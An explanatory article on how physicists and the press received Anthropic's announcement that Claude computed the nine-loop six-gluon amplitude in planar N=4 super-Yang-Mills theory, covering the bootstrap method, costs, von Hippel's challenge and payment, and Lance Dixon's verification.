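# How physicists and the press received Claude's nine-loop amplitude

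## The calculation and the announcement of 25 September 2026

On 25 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had computed the six-particle scattering amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory to nine loops. The best result by human physicists was eight loops, reached in 2023. Claude is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and can write and run code. According to Anthropic, it worked for several days with almost no supervision. The announcement was a guest post on the company's website, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), by Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist. Seven weeks earlier, he had publicly challenged AI companies to attempt this calculation.

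Physicists, bloggers and journalists then judged the result very differently. To follow their judgments, a reader needs a rough idea of what the amplitude is, how much of the method already existed and what Claude did on its own.

### Amplitudes, loops and a theory that does not describe nature

A scattering amplitude is the formula from which physicists calculate how likely particles are to collide and emerge in a given way. Except in very special cases nobody can write one down exactly, so physicists approximate it by a series:

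A = A₀ + g²A₁ + g⁴A₂ + g⁶A₃ + …

Here g measures the strength of the force between the particles, A₁ is the one-loop term, A₂ the two-loop term, and so on. The name comes from Feynman diagrams, the drawings with which physicists organise such calculations: every diagram for A₂ contains two closed loops, every diagram for A₉ nine. A particle travelling round a closed loop can carry any momentum, so each loop adds another integral over all the possible values. The number of diagrams grows as well. Each further loop therefore makes the answer more precise and far harder to compute. In the post that set the challenge, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), on the blog 4gravitons, von Hippel wrote that the work typically grows exponentially or even factorially with the number of loops. (A factorial is the product of all whole numbers up to a given one: 3 factorial is 6, 9 factorial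 is 362,880.)

Most calculations stop at two or three loops, and the most precise prediction in particle physics used five, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) in *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题*. Three-loop calculations are still a goal for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator near Geneva. The physicist Thomas Gehrmann estimated that predictions accurate to 1% will probably need them, according to von Hippel's notes on the field's 2026 conference (4gravitons, *Tag Archives*).

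Nine loops are within reach only because the calculation uses an artificial theory, planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills, in which no experiment will ever measure anything. It is a simplified relative of quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the version of Yang-Mills theory that describes the strong force, which binds quarks into protons. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills founded Yang-Mills theory in 1954, and the standard model of particle physics rests on it. "N=4" means that the theory has four supersymmetries, which relate matter particles to force-carrying ones. "Planar" means that physicists let the number of "colours", the charges of the strong force, grow without limit, so that only diagrams that fit on a flat sheet without crossing lines count.

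Physicists study the theory because its high degree of symmetry makes the answers orderly enough to find and check, while its gluons, the carriers of the force, still scatter in a recognisable way. Lance Dixon of SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, has contributed to every step of the six-particle record. In a seminar abstract, Dixon (2023) called the theory "an excellent model for scattering in QCD". Symmetry alone determines its amplitudes for four and five particles, but not for six.

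### How the bootstrap works

Specialists reach eight loops by using the bootstrap rather than evaluating diagrams one at a time. They write down every candidate formula of the expected type and remove those that break known physical rules until one remains. In *Antipodal Duality*, Dixon (2022) told an audience of colleagues that they do this "without ever peeking inside the loops". *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality* (Dixon and Liu, 2023), which set the human record, describes the steps in the most detail.

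In this theory an L-loop six-particle amplitude is a polylogarithm of weight 2L, a function that arises from 2L nested integrations over logarithms. Specialists encode such a function in its "symbol", a sum of words, each multiplied by a number. Each word has 2L letters, drawn from an alphabet of nine that are all built from three ratios of the particles' momenta. At nine loops a word has 18 letters, so there are 9¹⁸ possible words, or about 150 quadrillion.

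General principles rule out nearly all of them. Only three of the nine letters may open a word, because an amplitude can have its branch points (places where the function splits into several values) only where physics allows them. Certain letters may never stand side by side, a condition that specialists call the extended Steinmann relations. And since the order in which one differentiates a function cannot matter, further combinations drop out. Of the 81 possible pairs of neighbouring letters, 40 independent combinations survive all this. What remains is a list of allowed functions F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ, and the amplitude must be some mixture of them:

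A₉ = x₁F₁ + x₂F₂ + … + xₙFₙ

The x's are unknown fractions, and the remaining work is to find them. The six particles correspond to the corners of a hexagon, and rotating or reflecting the hexagon must leave the amplitude unchanged. When two neighbouring particles fly off almost parallel, and also in a certain limit of very high energy, the amplitude must approach a form that physicists know from a separate calculation. Because the F's are known functions, each of these conditions gives linear equations for the x's, the kind pupils solve at school with two or three unknowns.

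A toy case has three candidate functions, ln p, ln q and ln r. Suppose a rotation of the hexagon turns p into q, q into r and r into p. The mixture x₁ ln p + x₂ ln q + x₃ ln r stays the same under that rotation only if x₁ = x₂ = x₃. This reduces the three unknowns to one, which physicists can fix if they know the function's value in a single limit. The same logic applies at nine loops, but with tens of thousands of unknowns or more.

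The alphabet is an educated guess. If the true amplitude were not among the candidates, the equations would almost certainly have no solution, so finding exactly one answer is evidence that the guess was right. Physicists then test that answer against limits they did not use to find it. Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues (2019) reported in *Six-Gluon amplitudes in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* that two limits were enough to single out the answer through five loops, and that they needed extra data beyond that.

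The bootstrap avoids the integrals, but the formula still grows with each loop. Dixon and Liu estimate that, written out in full, it needs about five times as many functions for each additional unit of weight. Each loop adds two units, so the formula grows by a factor of about 25 per loop and reaches around a billion terms at seven loops. Specialists therefore store the answer in a nested form, describing each function by its derivatives, those derivatives by their own derivatives, and so on down to ordinary logarithms.

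So far the method has succeeded mostly in the simplified theory. In his conference notes on 4gravitons, von Hippel mentions a talk by Dmitry Chicherin on bootstrapping QCD amplitudes. As he understands it, that work yields only one part of each amplitude, and only for amplitudes physicists already had.

### From three loops to eight

Dixon, James Drummond and Johannes Henn reached three loops in 2011. Four loops followed in a series of papers, and in 2015 *The four-loop ratio function*, by Dixon, von Hippel and McLeod, added the data for a further part of the amplitude. A team of four reached five loops in 2016; the data are on the page *Hexagon bootstrapping with Steinmann*, by Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues. The 2019 paper by Caron-Huot and colleagues covered both six and seven loops. Von Hippel was an author of the 2016 and 2019 papers, so he knew first-hand the work he asked the machines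 to do. Dixon and his student Yu-Ting Liu completed eight loops in August 2023.

These numbers are for the simplest arrangement of the particles' spins, called "maximally helicity violating" (MHV). For the next simplest arrangement, the 2019 paper stopped at six loops.

Dixon and Liu reached eight loops through a smaller quantity, the three-particle form factor, rather than by extending the direct bootstrap by another loop. The form factor is the simplified theory's version of a process at the LHC in which two gluons produce a Higgs boson and another gluon. It depends on two variables instead of three, and its alphabet has six letters. In 2021 Dixon and three colleagues had noticed that reading every word of the form factor's symbol backwards and exchanging the variables in a fixed way gives the symbol of the six-particle amplitude, at least on a two-dimensional surface within the amplitude's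 three-dimensional space of variables. They named this antipodal duality. The support for it came from loop-by-loop checks, and McLeod (2023) listed evidence through seven loops in *An Antipodal Amplitude/Form Factor Duality*.

Dixon and Liu already had the form factor at eight loops. They reversed its symbol, which has 1.67 billion terms when written out, and then had to extend the result from the surface to the whole space. Nine functions vanish on the surface, so the amplitude could have included them without changing the result there. Symmetry reduced these to three, and the amplitude's known behaviour in a few limits eliminated the remaining three. The finished amplitude passed many further tests.

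That made five loops in twelve years, and then the advance slowed. In December 2025 Dixon was still lecturing on eight loops, for a different form factor, as the title of Dixon (2025), *Another 8 Loop Form Factor in Planar N=4 SYM*, indicates. Anyone who wanted to try nine loops had two tested, published methods and the data files from the earlier loops, but someone still had to apply the methods at a much larger size.

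### The run

Two physicists on Anthropic's staff took up the challenge in August. They worked on Claude Science, the company's platform for researchers, with a model named Fable 5.1. 新智元 gives the fullest account of their prompts. The first was a single sentence asking Claude to compute the six-particle amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops. In a later message, the researcher mentioned going to bed and being away for some hours, and asked Claude to carry on unless told to stop and to report every four to six hours. Claude chose its steps and wrote its own code, and some days later it had computed the amplitude by both methods in the literature.

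For the direct bootstrap, Claude used Python and SymPy, a free algebra library. On the form-factor route, extending the old method to nine loops would have produced a system of equations with 1.85 million unknowns, too many to fit in the machine's memory. Claude reduced the number to 76,000 by using antipodal duality to guess part of the form factor in advance and by applying symmetry. It solved the equations in whole-number arithmetic, which has no rounding errors, and repeated the work with several large prime numbers as a check. Translated back to the amplitude, the result has more than 30 billion terms on the two-dimensional surface alone, 18 times as many as at eight loops.

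The two routes gave the same answer. The reporter 张 (Zhang, 2026) wrote in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, that more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients matched without exception. This number is presumably so much smaller than 30 billion because it counts entries in the compact, nested form. So many fractions would not match by chance, and a coding error in one route would be unlikely to recur in the other, which starts from different variables and a different alphabet. The match is also evidence for antipodal duality at a loop order where nobody had tested it.

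The agreement between the two routes is weaker evidence against an error common to both, because the same model wrote both programs after drawing on the same papers. 张 calls the routes independent, but Claude used the duality to guess part of the form factor, and 新智元 does not explain what the guess was based on. If Claude used anything from the direct route's answer, the routes were less independent than they appear. An outside check was therefore useful, and Dixon carried one out over two weeks. Anyone with the skill can repeat it because Anthropic put the files on Zenodo, a public archive for research data.

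It is harder to verify how much Claude did alone, because the files contain the amplitude but not the history of the run. Von Hippel discussed this in a second post on 4gravitons, *It Got to My Field* (2026), on the day of the announcement. He had not seen the logs but believed the account, partly because the Anthropic physicists could look up details on the spot when he asked, and partly because they had not used an internal model, so other scientists would soon try similar problems and discover any exaggeration.

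The sources disagree about when Fable 5.1 was released. 新智元 gives 1 September, but the newsletter Latent.Space (2026), in *Claude Code's Next Era*, wrote on 29 September that the release was "last month", which would be August. The Anthropic physicists had told von Hippel by the end of August that they were done, so if 1 September is right, the run began on a model that outsiders could not yet use. Outsiders could use it by the time of the announcement, which is enough for von Hippel's argument about repeating the work.

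### The cost

新智元 and 张 both report that each of the two routes cost between $1,000 and $2,000 at the prices ordinary customers pay, for a total of a few thousand dollars.

Most of the money went on running the language model. For the direct bootstrap, 新智元 puts the cost of running the Python code at only about $100, which rented 96 processors for a week. The other $900 to $1,900 paid for Claude to read, plan, and write and correct code. The calculation was therefore 5% to 10% of the cost, consistent with von Hippel's statement on 4gravitons that the LLM accounted for 90% or more. His figure of "$1,000 or so" matches the low end of the range for one route. The $100 covers only the direct route and can't simply be doubled to cover both.

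The run used 96 processors for a week, or about 16,000 processor-hours. One of the calculations presented at the 2026 conference, on a different problem, took 100,000 hours, as von Hippel noted on 4gravitons. His challenge had asked for a solution that used only the computing power available to an academic, and the run easily met that condition.

These prices cover only the run. They exclude the working time of the two Anthropic physicists, Dixon's two weeks of checking, and the twelve years in which specialists developed the recipes. Any human team attempting nine loops would also have had the recipes for free.

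### Timeline

- **24–26 June 2026.** Physicists meet in Edinburgh to celebrate Dixon's career; the dates are on the slides of one speaker, Anastasiou (2026), in *Finite two-loop amplitudes*. Another speaker, Anastasia Volovich, declares the nine-loop calculation a benchmark for any "AI takeover". Von Hippel later credits her talk and the discussions there, on 4gravitons, with the idea for his challenge.
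- **7 August.** Von Hippel publishes the challenge. Nine loops is one of several problems on his list.
- **End of August.** Two Anthropic physicists tell him that Claude has solved it.
- **1 September.** Anthropic brings the result to Dixon, who begins to check it.
- **17 September.** Song He of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two colleagues post core data for their own nine-loop result on Zenodo. They had used OpenAI's GPT-6 for part of the work.
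- **25 September.** Anthropic publishes von Hippel's guest post.

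## Matt von Hippel, who set the challenge and wrote the announcement

Anthropic's physicists told von Hippel about the result before they took it to Dixon, and von Hippel's guest post was the first public account of it. He had written papers on four to seven loops. In his conference notes on 4gravitons, he recalls that he also helped organise the field's yearly conference in 2021 and worked on elliptic and Calabi-Yau functions, which are stranger and appear in other amplitudes. He has since left research and is now a freelance journalist.

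His recent work gives some idea of how he treats bold claims. In July 2026 he had articles in New Scientist and Quanta, and he gave the background to both in a blog post, *Bonus Info on Dark Energy and Muons* (2026). The New Scientist article covered a paper arguing that the expansion of the universe is not speeding up, so physicists don't need dark energy. He told his readers that most cosmologists disagree, and that in 2016 he had criticised the news coverage of a paper by Subir Sarkar, who also worked on the new one.

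In the guest post, von Hippel wrote that he was definitely no AI expert and had to rely on those who were, which was frustrating because they disagreed. Some well-informed people had told him that superintelligence was a few years away. Others, equally confident, thought that LLMs were near their limits and would never do impressive work in physics. Before forming an opinion, he wanted to see an LLM make progress on a familiar problem that he knew was hard because he had tried something similar himself.

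### The challenge of 7 August

Von Hippel's August post on 4gravitons begins with a pattern he calls a meme, in which scholars seem to be sceptical of AI until it gets to their field. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, Go players could reply that their game was too complex for a machine, until the program AlphaGo proved them wrong. When AlphaFold overtook human experts at predicting how proteins fold, scientists in other fields could reply that it depended on a mass of labelled data that they did not have. After LLMs learned to navigate the scientific literature and imitate a mathematical proof, sceptics could suggest that AI would find counterexamples and solve cute puzzles but never introduce a new concept, or that it would do well in mathematics, with its clear rules, but badly in physics.

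Von Hippel then knowingly did the same, calling his old field special despite the risk of saying so. He wrote that he would "really start to worry" once AI did something meaningful there.

Von Hippel counted a result as "meaningful" only if it went beyond the student-level work that AI had produced in the field so far. He named two problems that would qualify, the six-particle amplitude at nine loops and whether N=8 supergravity diverges at seven loops. N=8 supergravity is a theory of gravity with eight supersymmetries, twice as many as N=4 super-Yang-Mills, and a theory diverges when it gives an infinite answer where physicists need a finite one. He would also accept a calculation for gravitational waves or particle colliders that went one loop beyond the existing record.

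These problems are less similar than they look in a list. According to von Hippel's notes on 4gravitons, David Kosower said at the field's 2026 conference that the state of the art for gravitational waves was around four loops, and Zvi Bern said further progress was stuck on integrals that no publicly available program could handle. The nine-loop amplitude had a published method that avoids such integrals, so it was probably the easiest choice for a machine that is good at following instructions. Von Hippel later remarked that Anthropic had happened to pick a problem that was particularly easy to verify. Claude's success with it is therefore weak evidence that it could solve the others. Von Hippel seems to assume that Anthropic had not tried those, since he asked its physicists to contact one of the scientists involved before attempting any of them.

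He chose these problems because they looked computationally hard. He thought amplitudes researchers could in principle solve all of them with known methods, given far more computing power. Von Hippel considered what an AI's ideas accomplish more important than whether it can have new ones, which is what most people argue about. His reason came from the scenarios that frighten people most, in which an AI designs self-replicating nanobots from computer models of molecules, or manipulates people by simulating their minds. Critics have answered that no computer could do this much calculation, but their answer fails if an AI can find a way around such limits. So he proposed a smaller trial to see whether an AI with the computing power available to an academic could solve a problem that everyone expects to need much more.

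The guest post adds a second reason. Progress in mathematics comes from ideas, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody finds it. A mathematical triumph might be less impressive than it looks if the idea behind it was easy to find. Computation "felt more solid" to von Hippel because specialists believed they could estimate in advance how much of it a problem would take.

The challenge depends on that estimate. If an academic had enough computing power to calculate nine loops, an AI could pass without getting around any computing limit.

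The idea for the challenge came largely from a talk Anastasia Volovich gave in June, which von Hippel did not mention in August. He credited her, with her agreement, in his September post on 4gravitons, and quoted her as calling nine loops a benchmark "against which any 'AI takeover' should be measured". The University of Edinburgh lists her among Dixon's long-time collaborators.

Six weeks before von Hippel's post, a specialist had named the same target in front of the people who held the record, who had good reason to think it difficult. Anthropic's staff decided to try the problem after reading the post, which von Hippel calls "a bit of a self-fulfilling prophecy". These facts weigh against any suspicion that he chose the target to suit Anthropic, which later paid him as a writer.

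### The verdict of 25 September

On the day of the announcement, von Hippel answered questions about it on his blog, 4gravitons. One was how big the result was, given that AI had just solved a Millennium problem. He answered that nine loops had been a lot easier and cheaper.

It was easier because the problem had a clear recipe, which specialists had refined and explained over several papers. Von Hippel had expected that following the recipe to nine loops would take too much computing power, so that someone would have to invent a technique to avoid it, but no such technique was needed. As further evidence, he mentions that another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

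He insists that the recipe is not easy, and he expects many people to be surprised that an affordable program can carry it out with so little guidance. He was mostly unsurprised himself, because he had been following what scientists do with these tools. In his notes from the 2026 conference, for example, he mentions a talk by Zihan Zhou, who had worked with Nima Arkani-Hamed, and with help from Claude, to find a general formula in a problem about water waves. He also wonders whether Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, helped produce the field's many new software packages.

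Von Hippel called his field special in August, yet in September he said he was unsurprised. The two statements are consistent if he had misjudged the problem rather than the LLM. He already thought an LLM could follow a complicated recipe, but he overestimated how much computing the recipe needed. The Python code for the direct bootstrap cost about $100 to run.

That undoes most of the argument for the trial, which was meant to test whether an AI can get around a computational limit. The direct route had no such limit. Claude came closer to what he had in mind on the form-factor route, where it shrank a system of equations that would not have fitted in the machine's memory. But it did so with symmetry and antipodal duality, which is a clever use of known tools and far from simulating a human mind on a computer too small for it.

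The result also gives some reason to doubt the critics' side of the argument. Von Hippel had worked on this calculation himself, yet he greatly overestimated how much computing power the next step would need. A claim that a task is out of reach for lack of computing power may rest on a proof or on an expert's intuition, and the nine-loop result is a reason to trust the intuition less. Von Hippel does not draw this conclusion. He writes only that he didn't learn much about the bigger questions.

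Von Hippel compares the cost of the result with that of OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, announced earlier in September. That problem concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, and it is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. He cites a figure of $15 million for OpenAI's solution, against "$1,000 or so" for nine loops, a ratio of about 15,000 to one. Counting both of Claude's routes, which together cost $2,000 to $4,000, lowers the ratio to between 3,750 and 7,500 to one. The exact number matters little, because the nine-loop calculation had a known recipe and Navier-Stokes did not.

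From this he concludes that the nine-loop result is weak evidence about whether AI can achieve field-defining breakthroughs, but that it shows a lot about what a theoretical physicist with $1,000 to spare can do now. He has applied for grants that budget more than that each year for travel.

The first half of this conclusion is hard to dispute. The second half needs a qualification, because one success is not enough to estimate how often such runs fail. If a run costs $1,000 and succeeds with probability p, a physicist who keeps trying will spend an average of $1,000/p per result. If one attempt in five succeeds, that is $5,000. Only a very high failure rate would put such a calculation beyond an ordinary research grant, so his point holds for similar problems. It also assumes that the physicist can tell a success from a failure. Two routes and a list of known limits made that possible at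 nine loops, but many problems in physics offer no comparable checks.

Von Hippel's rule of thumb is that if you can't solve a problem, but think someone with better programming skills or expertise in another field could, then AI can probably solve it. The nine-loop calculation fits this rule well. He thinks quantum gravity does not, because physicists disagree about which unwelcome consequences to accept, and more technical skill would not settle that. An AI might end the dispute by being extraordinarily persuasive, but he does not count that as a scientific ability. He leaves judgement about experimental fields to the people who work in them.

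Von Hippel ends by warning against treating the result as the most the technology can do. He doubts that Anthropic could have done this six months earlier, and he thinks people who believe in a limit to the technology "need to argue for it". The remark about six months is a guess, since he reports no attempt with an older model.

### A paid witness

Anthropic paid von Hippel for the guest post, which discloses this at the end, and he explains the arrangement more fully on 4gravitons. He had asked for the money because he is a freelancer with no salary and would otherwise have been giving up his holidays. The rate was roughly in the middle of the range he would have earned from journalism in the same time. He told Anthropic beforehand that he would give his own opinion and that it could propose only light edits. He also avoided signing anything, even a non-disclosure agreement, so that he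 could tell his readers if the company pressured him. He says that it did not, and that it asked him to clarify a few things and give more detail on the science, which he did without changing his message. He does not expect further work from Anthropic.

These are sensible precautions, and a middling fee for one article is a poor reason for a journalist to risk his reputation. His verdict is better evidence of his independence, because a writer who wanted to please the company would hardly have told readers that the problem had a clear recipe, that another group had nearly solved it with much less AI, or that it felt "nuts" to use ten times more computer power than a human programmer would have needed.

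Besides money, von Hippel has some other interest in the story being a good one. The result made his challenge famous, sent readers from Anthropic's website to his blog, and built on methods he had helped develop. Anthropic also invited him to tell the story only after it had a success to report.

None of this matters much for whether the amplitude is correct, because nobody has to take his word for it. Dixon checked the answer, and Anthropic has published more than the formula. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian news site on computer security, reports in *Claude самостоятельно решил задачу квантовой физики за прежним пределом человеческих расчётов* that the material includes reference values and a description of the checks. In one check, the same procedure reproduced the known eight-loop result, and a thousand randomly chosen coefficients all agreed with the published ones. If even 1% of the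 coefficients had been wrong, a random sample of that size would have had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing every error.

SecurityLab also reports that Claude calculated the full amplitude, as a complete function, only once. Other methods confirmed parts of it and many of its coefficients, but nobody has repeated the whole calculation from the beginning. The agreement between the two routes therefore covers less than the phrase "two independent calculations" suggests.

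Readers do depend on von Hippel to know how much Claude did alone. He admits that he "didn't start out skeptical" and writes that he would ask for the model's logs if he had a reason to be suspicious, but he gives three reasons why he isn't.

The Anthropic physicists could answer von Hippel on the spot, without a polished message. This is good evidence that the run took place, since people who had made it up would have struggled with unexpected questions. It is much weaker evidence that Claude worked without their help, because physicists who had given it a few useful hints would have had the same records to consult and could have answered just as fluently.

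新智元 printed two of the messages the physicists sent to Claude, and neither contains any physics beyond the name of the problem. But the run lasted several days, and SecurityLab writes only that the physicists "mostly" asked Claude to go on and report its progress. A single well-timed suggestion, such as using antipodal duality when the equations no longer fitted in memory, could have saved a great deal of work. There is no sign that anybody made one, but only the logs could rule it out, and Anthropic has published neither the logs nor the programs that Claude wrote.

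Von Hippel also found the story plausible because it matched what he expected of Claude Science. That is a fair reason not to demand extraordinary proof, but it adds no specific evidence about this run, and he describes himself as no expert on AI.

His best reason is that other scientists can use the same model and would soon discover any exaggeration. This argument does not depend on his impression of anyone's honesty. Anthropic also has a motive to be accurate, since they could expose a false claim about a product it sells. But a fair repeat of the test would need a new problem, because a model can now look up the nine-loop answer. A natural candidate would be the amplitude for the next simplest arrangement of spins, which the 2019 paper calculated only to six loops. On 25 September the argument was still a prediction, because there was not yet any evidence from such checks.

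Von Hippel's account of Claude's independence is credible, but it is Anthropic's account, which he believed and passed on as an informed outsider. His judgement of the problem's difficulty has a firmer basis because he could draw on his own years of work.

### The October post

Three weeks later, on 16 October, von Hippel replied to some of his new readers in *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (2026). They had seen him write about AI solving a serious physics problem, and they sent him what they claimed were even greater discoveries they had made with AI. Journals and the moderators of arXiv, the main server for physics preprints, would not accept their work.

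Von Hippel means the title literally. He explains that scientists are specialists, and that for any good idea there is a short list of people who would be excited to see it and able to judge it. They are easy to find because they write the papers on the subject. Someone who writes to von Hippel instead has probably not read those papers, and is therefore more likely to have been taken in by nonsense.

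To illustrate the inference with invented numbers, suppose that amateurs with AI produce 2,000 "breakthroughs", of which 20 are right. People with a correct result mostly know whom to contact, so only one in 20 of them writes to von Hippel, while half of the others do. He then receives one correct result and 990 wrong ones. The chance that a breakthrough is right falls from one in 100 overall to one in 991 among those in his inbox. Any particular letter could still be the correct one, so the argument doesn't show that anyone's physics is wrong, but it gives a busy man a good reason not to check the mathematics.

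Von Hippel writes that he no longer follows the field closely enough to verify anything in detail, even on topics he used to research. He adds that part of the punchline of the guest post was that he has no clear idea what is now possible in the field. This is a frank account of what went wrong with his August estimate, and it limits how far anyone should rely on his next one.

It would not help to approach von Hippel in his role as a journalist either. He explains that science journalists are not supposed to evaluate a result alone. They have to find an independent expert who will speak well of it, or their editors won't publish. The nine-loop amplitude meets this standard, because Dixon had checked it before the guest post appeared. The claim that Claude worked almost unaided meets it less clearly, because no outside expert had examined the record of the run. An editor might well have asked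 for such a review before publishing a news story.

In the rest of the post, von Hippel writes about his own career. As an academic, he told himself for years that not enjoying papers and talks was just part of the job, until he realised that he had only a superficial desire to be a physicist. He then spent a year looking for work in industry, where employers wanted people who read about finance or did data science projects of their own accord. He now makes his living from something he had already been doing every week for more than a decade, for almost no reward. He advises his correspondents to use their AI on a subject whose technical literature they enjoy reading and can understand without the AI explaining it.

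## Lance Dixon and Song He, specialists in the field

Lance Dixon received Claude's answer on 1 September and took two weeks to check it. He held the eight-loop record with Yu-Ting Liu, so few people were better placed to find a mistake. He had also worked for years on training neural networks to predict amplitudes. On 17 September, at about the time he finished, Song He's group in Beijing published most of the same result.

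### Dixon's own neural networks

Dixon gave a talk about this work at Michigan State University on 10 April 2026, and the slides are public as *AI for Theory Data* (2026). He and his collaborators, among them Kyle Cranmer, François Charton and Matthias Wilhelm, treat an amplitude as text. They mostly used the three-particle form factor, which Dixon and Liu had used to reach eight loops. The form factor's symbol is made up of words, each with a whole number in front, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, can learn from these much as it learns from sentences.

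At six loops, the form factor's symbol has five million terms. In their first experiment, the team trained a transformer on some of the words and their numbers, then had it predict the numbers for other words. It got more than 98% of them right, and it learned the sizes of the numbers before their signs.

All of those answers were already known, and the team wanted unknown ones. Removing two letters from a twelve-letter word of the six-loop symbol, which can be done in 66 ways, leaves a ten-letter word of the five-loop symbol. The team found that a transformer could predict the number of the longer word from the numbers of the shorter ones. But it had to train on many examples from both loop orders, and there were hardly any for the step from eight loops to nine.

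By April the team was therefore training models on the equations that the numbers must satisfy, which physicists know at every loop order. It also collected "seeds", patterns that seem to continue for ever. In the form factor, the word that begins with the letter a and continues with nothing but f has the numbers −2, 8, −96, 1,920 and −53,760 at one to five loops. They follow a formula, in which L is the number of loops:

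c(L) = (−2)ᴸ × (2L − 2)! / (L − 1)!

Dixon's known results up to eight loops confirm the formula. At nine loops it gives −265,686,220,800, so Dixon could have written down this small piece of the answer months before Claude's run. His team had hundreds of similar patterns. People had found most of them, and a program that searches for formulas found some that people had missed.

One slide on future directions includes the question "Will this work?", about whether Dixon's models could predict the numbers from patterns. Claude's work didn't answer that question, because Claude wrote conventional programs that solve the equations. Dixon's team had considered that approach too, and was studying more efficient ways to solve the equations, described on a slide as "the (too many) linear equations".

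新智元 reports Dixon's remark that Claude is also a transformer, only about a million times larger than his. His models had between 4.5 million and 245 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. A million times that would be 4.5 trillion to 245 trillion, but his own slides put LLMs in the hundreds of billions, so the comparison is loose. It still explains why he could see Claude's success as a bigger version of something he was already attempting.

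### What two weeks of checking can establish

In his April talk, Dixon described amplitudes as "hard to generate for a big ansatz", meaning a long list of candidate functions, but easy to test once someone proposes an answer. The form-factor route involves 76,000 equations with 76,000 unknowns, and solving them by the usual method takes about n³/3 multiplications, or 150 trillion. Checking a proposed answer against the same equations takes about n², or 6 billion, which is 25,000 times fewer. Real systems contain many zeros, which reduces both figures, but checking still takes far less computation.

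Dixon said in April that his team had "enough relations to validate any symbol an AI model might propose", and added on the slide, "Challenge to the AI community." This was two months before Volovich's talk in Edinburgh and four months before von Hippel's post.

The press accounts do not list the tests that Dixon ran in September, but his earlier work gives a good idea of which ones he had available. Some tests are equations between neighbouring letters. The one-loop form factor has only six words, each with the number −2. One of the equations adds three of these numbers and subtracts the other three. The result must be zero, so a mistaken −3 in place of any one −2 would violate the equation. Equations of this kind hold at every pair of neighbouring positions in a word, and a nine-loop word has 17 such pairs, so a random error in the code would almost certainly violate some of them.

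These equations would miss a different kind of mistake. If all six numbers were −3, the sum would still be zero. More generally, a wrong answer passes whenever the error obeys the equations. To catch such errors, physicists compare the answer with values known from elsewhere. Dixon and Liu did this in 2023 for five situations, listed in the abstract of *An eight loop amplitude*: near-parallel particles, very high energies, a limit in which the amplitude splits into simpler amplitudes, and two special arrangements of the momenta, called the self-crossing and origin limits.

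Caron-Huot and colleagues found in 2019 that two limits no longer single out the answer beyond five loops, so a checker who used only those two could approve a wrong formula. A set of conditions that leaves only one solution avoids this problem, and 新智元 writes that Claude's equations for the form factor left exactly one.

The symbol also drops terms in the amplitude that contain constants such as π², so a function can have the correct symbol and still be wrong. The limits can reveal such an error because the complete function, including the constants, has to match there. The complete function is the part of Claude's work that most needs this check, since Claude computed it only once.

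Dixon's approval supports the amplitude but does not support Anthropic's account of the run. 张 seems to have this distinction in mind when she calls Dixon's verification independent but adds that physicists still need to examine and digest the details of the method.

Dixon remarked, according to 新智元, that he was verifying Claude's result while Claude was verifying all his team's past work. For many of the seeds, the team had fitted a formula with four free parameters to four known values, at five, six, seven and eight loops. Such a fit always succeeds, so the nine-loop value is the first that could prove the pattern wrong. If hundreds of these patterns hold at nine loops, it is very hard to believe that either the patterns or Claude's result is wrong. If one had failed, Dixon would have had to work out which of the two was wrong.

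### What Anthropic disclosed about money

One report on the announcement said that it disclosed financial ties between Anthropic and the researcher who validated the result, which would mean Dixon, but such a tie is unproven. The only certain payment is the one to von Hippel, which the notice at the end of the post discloses, according to 4gravitons. 新智元 and 张 describe Dixon's check but mention no payment to him. The report may be wrong about which man was paid, or the notice may cover both.

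A fee for two weeks of expert work or free use of Claude would be ordinary. Shares in the company would be more serious. But even then, Dixon would be taking a great risk by approving a wrong formula, because the files are on Zenodo and other specialists can run the same tests. Song He's group was especially well placed to do so because it had its own nine-loop data.

Dixon had other interests in the matter, some in favor of the result and some against it. The result ended his record, but it also relied on methods he had helped develop and supported antipodal duality, which he had helped discover, at one more loop. He and von Hippel had written papers together, so the man who set the challenge and the man who checked the answer were old colleagues. None of this affects whether a coefficient is right. A tie to Anthropic would matter more for Dixon's praise of Claude, because nobody can check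 that praise against a file.

### Dixon's reaction

Dixon added comments to the announcement, which 新智元 quotes in Chinese translation, so their tone is less certain than their substance. He said that most theoretical physicists he knew had long accepted that LLMs would change physics sooner or later but did not know when it would happen to them, and that for him it happened on 1 September.

He compared the calculation to building a house of cards or baking a soufflé, because a single wrong sign can ruin it. Such a calculation is hard even when the method is known, because each loop order builds on the ones below it and somebody has to write a great deal of code and get all of it right.

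新智元 also writes that Dixon and his team had been struggling with nine loops since 2023, without knowing how to proceed. That is probably too dramatic. They certainly wanted to reach nine loops, but they spent much of the time on other things. At a conference in April, Dixon and Li presented *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (2026), which gives an eight-loop result for a different form factor and describes patterns in its coefficients. Cranmer's response on X also suggests that the group was not working on nine loops the whole time. 新智元 quotes him as writing that he had just found out Anthropic had scooped his group and was still digesting it. He was not very surprised, but wished the group had had the time and resources to put into the problem.

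Dixon said he was not heartbroken, because his team had been trying to get a transformer to do this anyway and because Claude had used the methods he and his co-authors had developed. Claude had even delivered the answer in his team's format, which he joked was a favour to them. Claude probably used that format because the team's public data files for the earlier loops use it, and Claude needed those earlier results to build on and test against.

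Dixon also suggested that, apart from him and his co-authors, Claude might understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone in the world. This is reasonable as a statement about skill, because Claude had to fill in many steps that the papers leave to the reader to carry out both methods at a new loop order. But Song He's group also reached nine loops that month, so its members may understand the papers as well as Claude does.

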